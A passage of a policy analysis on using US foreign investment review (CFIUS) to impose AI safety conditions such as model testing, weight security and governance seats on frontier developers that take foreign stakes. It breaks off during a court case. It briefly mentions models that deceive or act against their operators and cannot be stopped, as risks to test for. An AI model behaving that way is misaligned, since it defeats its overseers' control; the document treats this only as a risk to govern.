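# Using foreign investment review to attach enforceable safety conditions to AI deals

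## How foreign investment review works and what an AI safety condition would add

In foreign investment review, a government examines foreign purchases of domestic companies, and of stakes in them, for national security risks. The government can approve a deal, block it, or approve it with binding conditions. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, conducts these reviews. Its conditions typically cover matters such as who may see a company's technology, where the company keeps its data, and who sits on its board. The main question here is whether such conditions could also impose AI safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

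The example throughout is a hypothetical deal in which a foreign state-owned fund pays $10 billion for 5% of a US frontier AI developer. The fund also gets a board observer seat, which lets it attend board meetings but not vote, and access to the company's models before their release.

### Why governments screen investment

Most governments want foreign capital. The United States takes in more than any other country, with a total of more than $5 trillion in 2022, according to *Foreign Investment in the U.S* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But an investor can get things a customer cannot, such as a view of unpublished technology or a say in what the company makes and for whom. GAO sorts the risks that CFIUS tries to reduce into four groups: secure supply and sound products, data and information security, closeness to sensitive sites, and transfer of technology.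 The example deal falls most obviously in the last group, since early access could show the fund's home government what the next models can do before the public knows they exist.

The United States built its review system in steps, each after a scare about a particular kind of buyer. An executive order created CFIUS in 1975 to monitor foreign investment. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)*, links the 1988 law that put the review process into statute to worries about Japanese purchases of defence-related firms. It links the 2007 law, which gave the committee itself a statutory basis, to a United Arab Emirates firm's plan to buy operations at six US ports. Treasury officials told GAO that the 1988 law contained no power to set conditions, so CFIUS relied on the government's general power to make contracts until the 2007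 law gave it that power. In 2018 Congress extended the committee's reach to some investments that bring no control over the company, so even a 5% stake can be reviewed.

### The committee and the path of a case

CFIUS has nine voting members: the Departments of the Treasury, State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, plus the US Trade Representative and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Labor are non-voting members. Commerce's membership matters for AI because the department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models under agreements with developers.

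Section 721 of the Defense Production Act gives the committee and the President their powers, which extend only to "covered transactions", the deals CFIUS may legally review. A case usually begins when the investor and the US company jointly file either a full written notice or a declaration, a short form to which CFIUS must respond within 30 days. Filing is voluntary for most deals but compulsory for some that involve critical technologies or foreign governments. Companies often file voluntarily because clearance brings a "safe harbor", which means CFIUS and the President will not normally reopen the deal unless, for example, a party misled the committee or seriously broke an agreement. A deal that nobody files stays open to review indefinitely.

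After accepting a notice, CFIUS has 45 days for a first review, during which the Director of National Intelligence analyzes the threat. If the committee still has concerns after the review, or needs more time, it opens an investigation of up to 45 more days, which it can extend once by 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that would give a foreign government control goes to investigation unless senior officials find that it will not harm national security. In 2025, more than half of all notices went to investigation. The median time for cases that closed at that stage was 91 days, excluding the weeks when a lapse in government funding paused the deadlines.

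CFIUS may then clear the deal, with or without conditions. The parties may also withdraw their notice, with the committee's permission, and either refile or abandon the deal. If no condition would resolve its concerns, CFIUS may refer the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to suspend or prohibit the deal. Before suspending or prohibiting it, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign investor might act in a way that threatens national security and judge that other laws are inadequate to deal with the threat.

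Presidents have rarely prohibited a deal. The Congressional Research Service lists 11 prohibitions since 1990, two of which the government ultimately did not enforce. This small number understates the committee's influence, because parties who expect a refusal tend to withdraw first. The possibility of a refusal also makes companies willing to accept conditions they would never volunteer.

### What a mitigation agreement is

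In *Mitigation Agreement*, the Department of Energy defines the term as an agreement between the parties to a covered transaction and one or more CFIUS agencies to reduce national security risks that other law cannot address. GAO uses the term broadly to cover national security agreements, letters of assurance, orders and conditions, and it has the same meaning here. A national security agreement is the most detailed of these and is a contract that both the companies and the agencies sign. An order or condition can bind a company without its signature.

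The Treasury picks a lead agency with relevant expertise to negotiate the terms. Once an agreement is in place, one or more monitoring agencies check that the companies comply with it. Since 2019 the Treasury has appointed itself as a monitoring agency on every new agreement, alongside at least one other department.

The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, provides for agreements or conditions in three situations:

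- **Clearing a deal.** CFIUS and the parties settle on terms that resolve the risk, and the deal goes ahead under them.
- **Interim protection.** The parties have already completed the deal, and CFIUS needs temporary safeguards until it or the President reaches a decision.
- **Abandonment.** The parties give up the deal, and CFIUS sets terms for an orderly exit, for instance to protect information while the investor sells its stake.

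For AI safety, agreements that clear a deal matter far more than interim measures or exit terms. Interim measures lapse once the government has decided, and most exit terms end when the investor has gone. A duty to let the government test each new model would achieve little if it expired within months, so it would have to be part of an agreement that clears a deal.

Such agreements generally have no end date, officials told GAO, but the law requires the Treasury and the lead agency to review each one periodically and to end or amend it when the threat no longer calls for it. In 2025 CFIUS terminated 23 agreements and conditions. In its America First Investment Policy, the White House (2025) promised to stop using complex, open-ended agreements for investments from foreign adversary countries, and added that agreements in general should consist of actions "that companies can complete within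 a specific time". That standard suits an order to move a server or replace a supplier, but it suits AI safety duties poorly because a frontier developer keeps training new models and has to protect each of them. An agency drafting such a duty would probably need to limit it to a set number of years or explain why it should be an exception.

### How often CFIUS uses conditions

In its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS gave the following figures.

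| Caseload in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Covered transactions reviewed or assessed | 347 |
| of which declarations | 140 |
| of which full notices | 207 |
| Investigations | 114 |
| Withdrawals of notices | 61 |
| Notices with mitigation measures or conditions | 25 (about 12% of notices) |
| Notices cleared under a mitigation agreement or order | 15 (about 7% of notices) |
| Agreements and conditions in force at year end | 234 |

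Ten of the 25 involved temporary or exit arrangements. CFIUS made agreements over two abandoned deals, the Treasury attached conditions to the abandonment of five more, and three notices involved interim measures. That leaves 15 deals across the whole economy that went ahead in 2025 under the kind of lasting agreement an AI safety duty would need.

The percentages in the table are the committee's own. Those in commentary vary, depending on whether a deal that the parties withdraw and refile counts once or twice. The official total counts it twice. The law firm Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) gives the same 15 clearances as 7% of all notices and 9% of distinct ones.

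New agreements have become less common. *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), by the law firm Dechert, counts 41 clearances with mitigation in 2022, 35 in 2023 and 16 in 2024. Dechert notes that the fall began before the present administration and that the data do not show its cause. But the number of agreements in force, which rose from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022 by GAO's count, has stayed near that level since.

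Most of the 61 withdrawals came after CFIUS had told the parties that their deal posed a risk, and the parties wanted more time to consider the terms CFIUS wanted. They refiled 51 of the notices. They abandoned seven deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed, and three for commercial reasons. A company can therefore refuse an AI safety condition, but it may lose the investment by doing so. The strength of that threat depends on how badly the developer needs this investor's money.

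A planned US programme would vet frequent foreign investors in advance to speed up their reviews. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that an official expects it to start in 2027. The Congressional Research Service lists the programme's effect on the outcome of reviews as an open question. A state-owned fund that regularly invests in American technology might apply.

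### Three AI safety duties

The duties that a condition might carry are evaluation access, security standards and governance seats.

Evaluation access is the right of a government or independent body to test a model, including before release. In the example deal, the developer might have to give CAISI each new model some weeks before the fund or the public could use it, so that testers could check whether it helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. This is the least familiar duty for CFIUS. The committee's long list of example measures for 2025 does not include model testing. The nearest items, inspection rights and outside audits, are used to check whether a company is keeping its agreement rather than to measure what its products can do. But the list is only illustrative and the agreements are confidential, so the omission is weak evidence that no agreement has included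 such testing.

A security standard is a required level of protection for a company's most sensitive assets. For a frontier AI developer, those are above all the model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A condition could limit which employees can access the weights, keep them on separate networks, and require the company to store them only at approved sites in the United States. CFIUS already has close equivalents for all of these measures. Its 2025 examples include access limits, segregated computer networks and a requirement to keep certain facilities in the country. An AI condition would add a level of protection designed to prevent a capable state from stealing the weights.

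Governance seats give someone answerable to the government a place in the company's decisions. This is usually a security director, a board member whom the government approves and who makes sure the company keeps its agreement. A stronger form is a golden share, which lets a government veto specified decisions regardless of how much of the company it owns. CFIUS has long experience with approved directors and observers, and the national security agreement that allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel in 2025 gives the government some rights in that company. These arrangements usually serve to limit a foreign owner's influence. An AI safety version might have the director object to the release of a model that had failed its tests, even if the foreign investor had no part in the decision.

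### Investor risk and model risk

That last example raises the distinction between investor risk and model risk, which much of the legal argument depends on. Investor risk is harm that a foreign investor could cause through its stake. The fund might pass technical secrets to its home government, copy a model during early access, or use its board seat to learn about the company's defence work. Model risk is harm that a model could cause regardless of who owns the company, for example by helping a criminal hack a hospital or by acting against its operators' instructions.

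The risk from the investor is separate from the risk from the model. If the fund sold its 5% stake to an American pension fund, the investor risk would largely disappear, but the model would be just as dangerous.

Section 721 covers the first kind of risk. CFIUS may set conditions only for a risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", a test discussed in the section on linking duties to risks. Some of the three duties meet this test more easily than others. A strong security standard for model weights reduces both kinds of risk because it protects against theft by the fund or anyone else. Evaluation access mostly addresses model risk, so an agency would have to show why this investor's presence makes evaluation necessary. The agency could point to the fund's early access, since the fund would be handling models whose dangers nobody outside the company had yet measured. Governance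 seats may or may not meet the test, depending on which decisions they cover.

A safety condition is attractive because the alternatives are weak. The US may lack a comprehensive national framework for AI, though federal regulators still influence how the industry builds, as PYMNTS's *National Security Concerns Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Development* (2026) describes. The main federal arrangement with AI companies is a voluntary accord between the White House and six frontier developers. Under it, the government may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to Daws's *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (2026). Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility that should not be left to private business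 decisions. A mitigation agreement would turn at least part of that responsibility into a duty the government can enforce with penalties or in court. But it would bind only developers that had taken foreign money in a covered transaction, not rivals with purely American investors.

For an AI safety condition to work, CFIUS must have the power to review the deal, and the condition must address a risk that the deal creates. The agencies must also write terms for testing, security or governance that are precise enough to check, monitor compliance for years, and be willing to punish a breach. The next sections discuss these steps in order and compare each with the record of past agreements. They then cover other countries' practice, voluntary commitments and general AI rules.

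## Checking whether an AI deal can be reviewed

CFIUS can attach conditions only to a covered transaction, so an agency that wants an AI safety condition must first find a deal that qualifies. Treasury regulations (31 CFR part 800) cover two main kinds. A covered control transaction gives a foreign person control of a US business. A covered investment gives a foreign person a smaller stake, with certain rights attached, in a US business that handles critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The regulations call such a company a TID US business, for technology, infrastructure and data.

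The example deal is probably a covered investment because of the board observer seat and the personal data the developer holds on its users. The fund's early access to unreleased models may not count.

### The investor and the company

A foreign person is a foreign national, government or company, or any entity that one of these controls. The Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) contains the full regulations with worked examples. Under these regulations, a state-owned fund that holds its shares through an American subsidiary is still a foreign person, because the foreign state controls the subsidiary. A company registered abroad can avoid being classed as a foreign person if US nationals own most of it and no foreign person controls it.

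A US business is any entity engaged in interstate commerce in the United States, whoever owns it. The developer in the example qualifies, and so does the US branch of a foreign AI company. A foreign developer that licenses its models to American customers from abroad does not qualify if it has no staff or assets in the country.

"Excepted investors" from some allied states can take a small stake with a board seat without review, but CFIUS can still review a deal that gives them control. The list of eligible states began with Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The fund in the example is from a state that is not on the list.

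### Control

Control means the power to "determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity", according to *Control* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The power counts even if its holder never uses it, and can come from shares, board seats, a special share or a contract. Important matters include selling the main assets, approving the budget, closing research facilities, choosing new lines of business and dismissing senior managers.

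An investor's rights can matter more than the size of its stake in determining whether it controls a company. In one of the regulation's examples, an investor with 13% of the shares, one of seven board seats and ordinary minority protections does not have control. In another, an investor with 9% has control because it can veto important matters such as the dismissal of senior executives. The fund in the example deal has 5%, a seat without a vote and no vetoes, so it has no control. It might gain control if it negotiated a veto over which models the developer trains next. CFIUS could then review the deal whatever technology or data the developer handles.

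### Smaller stakes with rights attached

A stake that falls short of control is a covered investment if it gives the foreign person at least one of three things in a TID US business. The legal reference site FindLaw reproduces the list:

- access to material nonpublic technical information
- a seat or observer rights on the board, or the right to nominate someone to it
- any involvement in substantive decisions, other than by voting shares

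A stake of any size can be a covered investment. In one of the regulation's examples, a 4% stake in a maker of critical technology qualifies, with the right to observe board meetings. A right to be consulted counts as involvement in decisions, even if the investor never uses it, and the relevant decisions range from research budgets to cybersecurity. The fund's observer seat therefore meets this part of the test if the developer is a TID US business.

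### Whether model weights are a critical technology

The weights of even the most advanced AI model are a "critical technology" only if they fall under one of the categories set out in US regulations. The eCFR's *Critical technologies* lists weapons and defence services on the US Munitions List, some nuclear items, dangerous biological agents, and emerging technologies controlled under a 2018 law. It also includes many items on the Commerce Control List, the main US export control list for goods with both civilian and military uses.

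The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Commerce Department never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would drop it. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded it in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new controls in that document cover chips and remote access to data centres' computing power, so weights as a class appear to be off the control lists today. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any regime for licensing weights should include free speech protections, whether or not the weights are legally speech.

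The government has still used export controls against particular models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported that the White House was facing growing criticism by the end of the month. The restriction seems to have been short, judging by the title of *OpenAI offers feds a stake, Anthropic gets out of AI model jail* (Hof, 2026), published July 3.

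An order to one company about two models does not obviously put anything on the Commerce Control List, so it probably would not make those models critical technologies for CFIUS. But if a similar order covered the developer's next model, the fund in the example deal would need an export licence for its early access, whatever CFIUS decided.

A developer may also qualify by designing advanced AI chips, which the Commerce Control List covers. A company that designs a critical technology counts even if another firm manufactures it. Google and OpenAI design AI chips, so they probably qualify if their chips are powerful enough to be on the list.

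### Personal data and infrastructure

For a developer with a popular chatbot, sensitive personal data is a more dependable basis for review. This includes data about a person's health, location or financial distress. In most cases the company must have held such data on more than a million identifiable people during the previous 12 months. That minimum does not apply to a company that tailors its products to US agencies with national security responsibilities, as developers do when they offer special government versions of their models.

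Many people describe their illnesses or debts to chatbots, often from accounts tied to an email address. A developer with tens of millions of users would struggle to argue that it holds health data on fewer than a million of them. The category for private messages probably does not apply, because it covers services whose main purpose is communication between users. A developer that sells only to businesses and keeps no conversation records might not be covered at all.

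Critical infrastructure is less likely to bring an AI deal under review. For smaller stakes, the regulations use a fixed list that includes internet exchange points, large pipelines and control systems for public water supplies. A developer would have to own, operate or service something on the list, and training AI models alone does not count.

### Why early access may not count

Material nonpublic technical information has a narrow meaning. Under the definition FindLaw reproduces, it must concern critical infrastructure or be necessary to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. If a developer is a TID US business only because of its users' data, technical access to its models does not count as access to such information. Even if model weights were on the control lists, trying out an unreleased model might not give the fund the know-how to build one.

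The example deal is reviewable because it includes an observer seat. If the parties removed the seat, they could keep the early access, arguably the more dangerous term, and argue that CFIUS had no power over the deal. The Commerce Department could narrow this gap by putting the weights of advanced models on the Commerce Control List on suitable grounds. In later deals, access to the developer's training methods would then be much more likely to count as grounds for review.

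### When the parties must file

The eCFR's *Mandatory declarations* sets two main triggers for compulsory filing. The first applies when an investor takes at least 25% of the votes in a TID US business and a single foreign state holds at least 49% of the investor. The fund's 5% stake is far too small to meet this test.

Under the other trigger, the parties must file if the US company makes or designs a critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. This trigger probably does not apply to a developer whose only advanced product is its models. For one that designs advanced chips, it depends on the investor's home country. The November 2026 export rule restored licence requirements for advanced chips, and for related software and technology, to several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*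 (2026). One of those groups, D:4, includes Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. A Gulf fund that wanted an observer seat at a developer that designs these chips would probably have to file at least 30 days before completing the deal.

Otherwise filing in the example is voluntary, though the parties might still file for the safe harbor.

### Deals that fall outside

The easiest way to avoid review is to give up the special rights. A foreign investor that buys 7% of a developer's shares on the open market, purely as a passive investment, is outside both kinds of covered transaction. If CFIUS has already cleared a fund's 4% stake with an observer seat, the fund can also buy another 5% without a new review, as long as it gains no new rights or control. An agency that wants a safety condition therefore needs to ask for it during the first review, because a later funding round may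 not trigger another.

Investments through funds and loans can also fall outside review. A foreign state can invest in an American-managed fund and sit on its advisory board. The eCFR gives an example in which such an investor is not subject to review because it cannot control the fund and gets no technical information or board rights in the companies the fund backs. An ordinary loan to a developer is not a covered transaction either, but it can become one if the lender gets a board seat or a share of profits. If the developer is about to default, CFIUS can review the loan before the lender takes over the business.

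Most commercial contracts are also outside the scope of CFIUS review. In the regulation's examples, a foreign company can buy a US manufacturer's entire annual output of armoured vehicles, or license the technology to build them, without entering into a covered transaction. By the same reasoning, a foreign government could sign a large cloud contract with a developer, or license its models, without CFIUS review. Buying proprietary software alone does not count as buying a US business. By that logic, a foreign company could buy a copy of a model's weights, and only export controls would restrict the purchase.

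A foreign company that starts a new American laboratory and recruits a rival's researchers one by one has not acquired a US business, but it may have if it also takes over the rival's equipment, software and customer lists. CFIUS can also review arrangements designed to avoid its jurisdiction, so a company that splits one acquisition into mass hiring and a licence still runs some risk of review.

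For AI safety the largest gap is funding from wholly American sources, which is entirely outside the committee's reach.

### Cerebras and G42

The chipmaker Cerebras and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 tried to remove a deal from review by changing its terms. G42 had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 15, 2025, according to NBC Miami, and the companies voluntarily notified CFIUS of the sale. They then changed the shares from voting to non-voting and concluded that CFIUS no longer had jurisdiction. In September 2024 they asked to withdraw their notice, as AGBI's *Cerebras IPO still in limbo over US fears on Abu Dhabi stake* (2025) reported.

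The argument that the shares were non-voting only partly answered the legal question. Non-voting shares are still an equity investment, and whether an investment is covered depends on access, board rights and involvement in decisions. An investment by a non-voting shareholder with an observer seat can therefore fall under review. G42 also had commercial influence, since it provided more than 80% of Cerebras's revenue. Being a large customer is not a covered transaction, but the definition of control includes power that comes from a contract.

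The change did not end the review quickly. Withdrawal requires the committee's permission, and the review was still delaying the company's stock market listing in late March 2025, according to CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). AGBI attributed the concern partly to G42's past ties with the Chinese company Huawei. G42 had cut those ties to get a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft cleared. On March 31 Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with CFIUS, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025). That phrase could mean that CFIUS cleared the deal or accepted the argument about jurisdiction.

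The Cerebras case suggests that restructuring a deal can weaken the committee's legal position without removing its practical power. Cerebras wanted to go public, and an unresolved security review made that difficult. A frontier developer planning to go public would face similar pressure, but one that could raise the money from other private sources would face less.

### Which developers have foreign investors

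Several leading US developers have taken foreign money, much of it from Gulf states. Abu Dhabi owns part of Anthropic, according to Biddle's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, increased its investment in Anthropic during that round. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank led OpenAI's 2025 funding round of up to $40 billion.

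| Developer | Foreign investors | Likely reach of CFIUS |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Abu Dhabi and QIA | Depends on their rights |
| OpenAI | SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund | Depends on their rights |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Gulf funds, including QIA and MGX | Depends on their rights |
| Google and Meta | Mostly holders of publicly traded shares | Very limited |

Press coverage does not appear to mention a CFIUS review of any of the stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI. This is weak evidence that none took place, because filings are confidential and companies rarely publish an investor's exact rights. Cerebras made its filing public by describing it in its prospectus. Anthropic has filed draft papers for a stock market listing, so its prospectus might reveal a similar filing.

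Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from their other businesses, so they have little need for a foreign investor who would want special rights. The committee has no jurisdiction over most Chinese developers because they are not US businesses.

Rising valuations may make foreign investment review less useful for imposing safety conditions, even when a deal includes foreign money. The example deal values the developer at $200 billion. Biddle describes Anthropic as nearly a trillion-dollar firm, and at that valuation $10 billion buys only about 1%. A 1% stake with an observer seat can still be a covered investment, but an investor that small has less power to demand a seat.

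Some investors never reach a review because companies exclude them first. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out* (2026) reports that some American AI companies, including SpaceX, were excluding Chinese investors from their stock market listings. CFIUS will therefore often be bargaining with investors from friendly states, whom the government also wants to attract.

### The Known Investor Program

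The Known Investor Program, a planned fast-track scheme, is meant for investors of this kind. Under the Treasury's plans (Federal Register, 2026), CFIUS would collect detailed information about a foreign investor before the investor files a particular deal. The Treasury has run a pilot with some of the most frequent filers. It says participation alone would not guarantee any outcome, so CFIUS could still demand conditions.

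The proposed entry rules favour frequent investors. An investor would need to have submitted at least three covered deals in the past three years and expect to submit another within 12 months. It could not have its headquarters in an adversary country, and an adversary government could not own more than 10% of it. An investor would also be ineligible if it knowingly used equipment from companies on certain US restriction lists. That could exclude a Gulf fund whose own network includes Huawei equipment.

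The programme would probably both help and hinder efforts to attach AI safety conditions. Faster reviews would reduce the pressure that delay puts on the parties, and a fund that had already passed extensive checks might resist new conditions more firmly. But CFIUS would know more about the fund, because the proposed questionnaire asks which vetoes the investor normally demands, how often it uses them, and whether it sees the technology of the companies it owns. Those answers could help an agency show why the fund's access to unreleased models created a risk.

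The programme would also give investors a reason to keep their agreements, because a fund that received written notice of a material breach would lose its eligibility for five years. This would deter the fund more than the developer, which would have most of the safety duties.

### Rules on American investment abroad

The United States also restricts some American investment in foreign technology companies, mainly in China. These rules cover AI but work differently from CFIUS review. Under the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*, American investors must notify the Treasury of some deals and may not make others. The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the rule's first 21 months.

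In October 2026, the U.S. Treasury proposed regulations to carry out a law that Congress passed in December 2025, and it is accepting comments until December 7. The proposal, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), would still divide the deals it covers into those that must be notified to the Treasury and those that are prohibited. Neither category involves negotiating terms with the companies. The existing rule lets the Treasury exempt a deal in the national interest, and it appears to allow conditions on such an exemption. Those conditions would apply to an American investing in a foreign company, so they would be of little use for placing safety duties on a frontier developer in the United States.

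## Linking a safety duty to a risk the deal creates

Even when CFIUS can review a deal, it can attach a condition only to reduce a national security risk that the deal creates. In the example deal, an agency could require the developer to guard its model weights from the fund. It could probably also require tests of the models that the fund will use before release. It probably could not require safety tests of every model the developer trains, or give the government a veto over public releases.

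### The legal test

Section 721, in the U.S. Code, lets CFIUS set conditions for "any party to the covered transaction". The developer is a party, so a condition can bind it as well as the fund. This matters because the developer would have to carry out most AI safety duties.

According to CFIUS, the committee may use conditions only after determining that:

- other laws do not give adequate authority to address the risk
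- the conditions will resolve the risk
- the conditions are reasonably calculated to be effective, to let the government verify compliance, and to allow effective monitoring and enforcement

The rule about other laws has a weaker legal basis than the rest. The statute applies it to a President who wants to block a deal, and Executive Order 11858, which governs the committee's work, extends it to conditions. A President could probably relax it for conditions by amending the order, but only Congress could remove the requirement that the risk come from the deal.

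The order also requires an agency to give the committee a written statement before it proposes a condition to the companies, describing the risk and the measures the agency believes are "reasonably necessary" to address it. A Commerce official who wanted a testing duty would have to persuade the Treasury and other members that the fund's stake made testing necessary.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

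CFIUS must base every condition on an analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence, supported by credible evidence. CFIUS defines the threat as a foreign person's intent and capability to harm national security. The vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the US business leaves it open to harm. The consequences are the effects that could reasonably follow if the foreign person exploited that vulnerability.

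In the example deal, the threat might be that the fund's home government wants advanced AI for its military and has previously used investments to get technology. The vulnerability would be the developer's valuable secrets, which the fund could reach through its early access and its board observer. The consequence might be that a foreign military gets a powerful hacking tool months before US agencies have prepared for it.

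The definition of threat is the main obstacle to general AI safety duties. A model that might deceive its operators is not a foreign person, so its dangers count only if a foreign person could exploit them.

CFIUS published a matrix of common risks on July 29, 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *CFIUS Issues New Risk Matrix and Mitigation Guidance* (2026). None of its eight categories covers harm that a product causes by itself. The example deal fits best under technology transfer, though information security and cybersecurity are also possible. The "product integrity" category is less relevant to AI safety than its name suggests, because it concerns a foreign person who might degrade a product that the US government needs for critical missions. If the developer sold models to the military, this category could justify tests for tampering, but the argument would be weak in the example because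 a fund with 5% and a silent observer would have little chance to tamper with anything.

The sample measures in the CFIUS matrix include "periodic source code reviews and testing", a closer precedent for evaluation access than anything in the committee's list of measures for 2025. CFIUS staff describe the samples as illustrative, not policy. The samples show that the committee is willing to examine a company's product, but they don't support testing unrelated to the investor.

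### Four duties in the example deal

| Duty | Main risk it addresses | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights against the fund | The fund or its government copies a model | Passes |
| Testing models the fund will use early | The fund's government gets a dangerous capability that nobody outside the company has measured | Arguable, with a good case |
| Testing every model for loss of human control | A model acts against its operators, whoever owns the company | Fails |
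| Government veto over public releases | Members of the public misuse a model, or it causes an accident | Fails |

A condition that keeps the fund away from the weights is easy to link to a risk the deal creates. The deal gives the fund contacts inside the company and regular use of its unreleased models, and either could help the fund's home government steal a model. Monitors can check access logs and confirm that networks are separate. It is less clear how much protection the agency may require. Ordinary access limits would keep out an observer and a few fund employees, but stopping a skilled intelligence service would cost far more. To justify the higher level, the agency would need evidence that the fund's government might use such a service against the developer, or that the fund might help a third country do so. CFIUS already considers an investor's ties to third parties.

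Export controls can make it harder to meet the requirement that other laws be inadequate. If the Commerce Department put advanced model weights on its control list, the parties could argue that export licensing already dealt with the risk. The reviewing agency could answer that a licence controls what the developer hands over but does little to prevent theft.

The agency has the stronger argument on testing the models that the fund will use early. If an untested model could plan attacks on US power grids, the deal would give that ability to a foreign government's fund. A test before each handover addresses that risk directly, and the agency can verify that each test took place.

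The parties could reply that CFIUS should remove early access from the deal, which would eliminate the risk with less burden. The agency would then have to explain why testing was reasonably necessary. The most plausible reason would be that the parties wanted to keep the access. On this reasoning, a bad test result could stop the fund from getting the model but could not stop the developer from releasing it to the public.

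Loss of human control means that a model acts against its operators' instructions and they cannot stop or correct it. A general duty to test for this probably cannot be linked to the deal, because the danger does not depend on the investor. An agency would have a weak argument that the fund's $10 billion would bring the danger sooner by paying for more capable models, since $10 billion from an American pension fund would have the same effect. The committee would also still need to identify a foreign person with the intent and capability to do harm. Section 721 lets the committee consider any factor it finds appropriate, but only to judge the effects of the deal.

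The general duty also has a practical weakness. Researchers have no agreed test that can show a model will stay under control, so CFIUS would struggle to conclude that testing had resolved the risk.

A narrower version might pass if the fund planned to run unreleased models in its own data centres, because the deal would then put them somewhere the developer could not easily watch or shut down. An agency could reasonably ask for control tests before those models left the company. The case would be weaker if the fund only paid in instalments tied to launch dates. Those terms would press the developer to hurry, but they would be poor evidence that the fund intended to harm national security.

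A government veto over public releases would be easy to monitor, but it would not address a risk the deal creates, because a public release gives the fund only what everyone else gets. A veto over which models the fund receives early would address such a risk. The government's rights in U.S. Steel are a weak precedent for anything broader, because Nippon Steel was buying the whole company and the deal gave it power over the decisions those rights cover.

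The scope of a duty therefore depends on what the investor gets. If the fund has early access to every new model, a duty to test each one before access would cover everything the developer trains. If the parties limit the fund to one model, they also narrow the duty CFIUS can justify.

### What changes if the companies agree

Companies want their deals to close, so an agency could ask them to accept conditions it could not impose. A developer that already tests its models might readily agree to let CAISI test all of them.

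A company's consent does not by itself give CFIUS power over model risk. Under the U.S. Code, the same limits apply whether the committee enters into an agreement or imposes a condition, and it needs a risk analysis even to negotiate.

In practice, once the companies consent to a safety duty, few people are left who might object to it. Agreements are confidential, and the companies that know the terms have accepted them. A rival or a user of the developer's models would probably never learn of the duty, and would struggle to show the kind of personal injury that federal courts require before they hear a case. Certain members of Congress can ask for a briefing on compliance, but they must keep what they learn confidential.

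The weakness might appear only when the government tried to enforce the term. Suppose the developer agreed to general control tests, stopped doing them after three years and faced a penalty. It could argue that CFIUS never had the power to agree to such a term. A court might hold the developer to its promise because it had benefited from the deal, but CFIUS could not count on that, so the duty might last only as long as the developer was willing to comply.

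An agency might try to avoid the problem with a separate contract. CAISI could sign a testing agreement with the developer under the Commerce Department's own powers, while CFIUS cleared the investment without that term. The executive order allows such contracts, but it forbids agencies to tie them to their actions in a CFIUS review or to enforce them under Section 721. An agency that hinted that clearance depended on the testing agreement would violate the order, and without that link the agreement would be voluntary.

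The order also bars conditions that make a company promise to obey existing law or accept an agency's existing powers, except in extraordinary circumstances. So an agency could not use the deal merely to get the developer's written consent to some other AI rule.

### The pressure of delay

CFIUS can suspend a pending deal during its review. It can also give companies as little as three days to respond to proposed conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Penalties and Stronger Enforcement Authorities on Foreign Investment in U.S*. Companies that need longer often withdraw and refile, which restarts the review period. The CFIUS annual report shows that parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025, 58 of which had reached the investigation stage.

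Delay is expensive for a developer that has promised to pay for chips and data centres, and it can happen without the government intending it. In 2025, lapses in federal funding paused the review deadlines in active cases for more than 120 days in total. A developer facing that uncertainty might accept a testing duty it could probably defeat in court.

The fund has its own reasons to cooperate. Investors from the United Arab Emirates accounted for 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, so an Emirati fund would expect to deal with the committee again. It would also lose little by accepting duties that fall on the developer. An agency could therefore get the fund to agree first, which would leave the developer as the only party resisting.

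This pressure has limits, because the parties can drop the observer seat or the developer can look for American investors instead. An agency that asks for too much may lose the whole deal, including the protections it could have justified for model weights.

### What a court can review

In the leading case, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon in March 2012. The projects were in or near airspace that the US Navy restricts for training. Ralls notified CFIUS only after the purchase. The committee ordered it to stop building and keep off the sites, and in September President Obama ordered it to sell them. Neither the committee nor the President showed Ralls any of the evidence.

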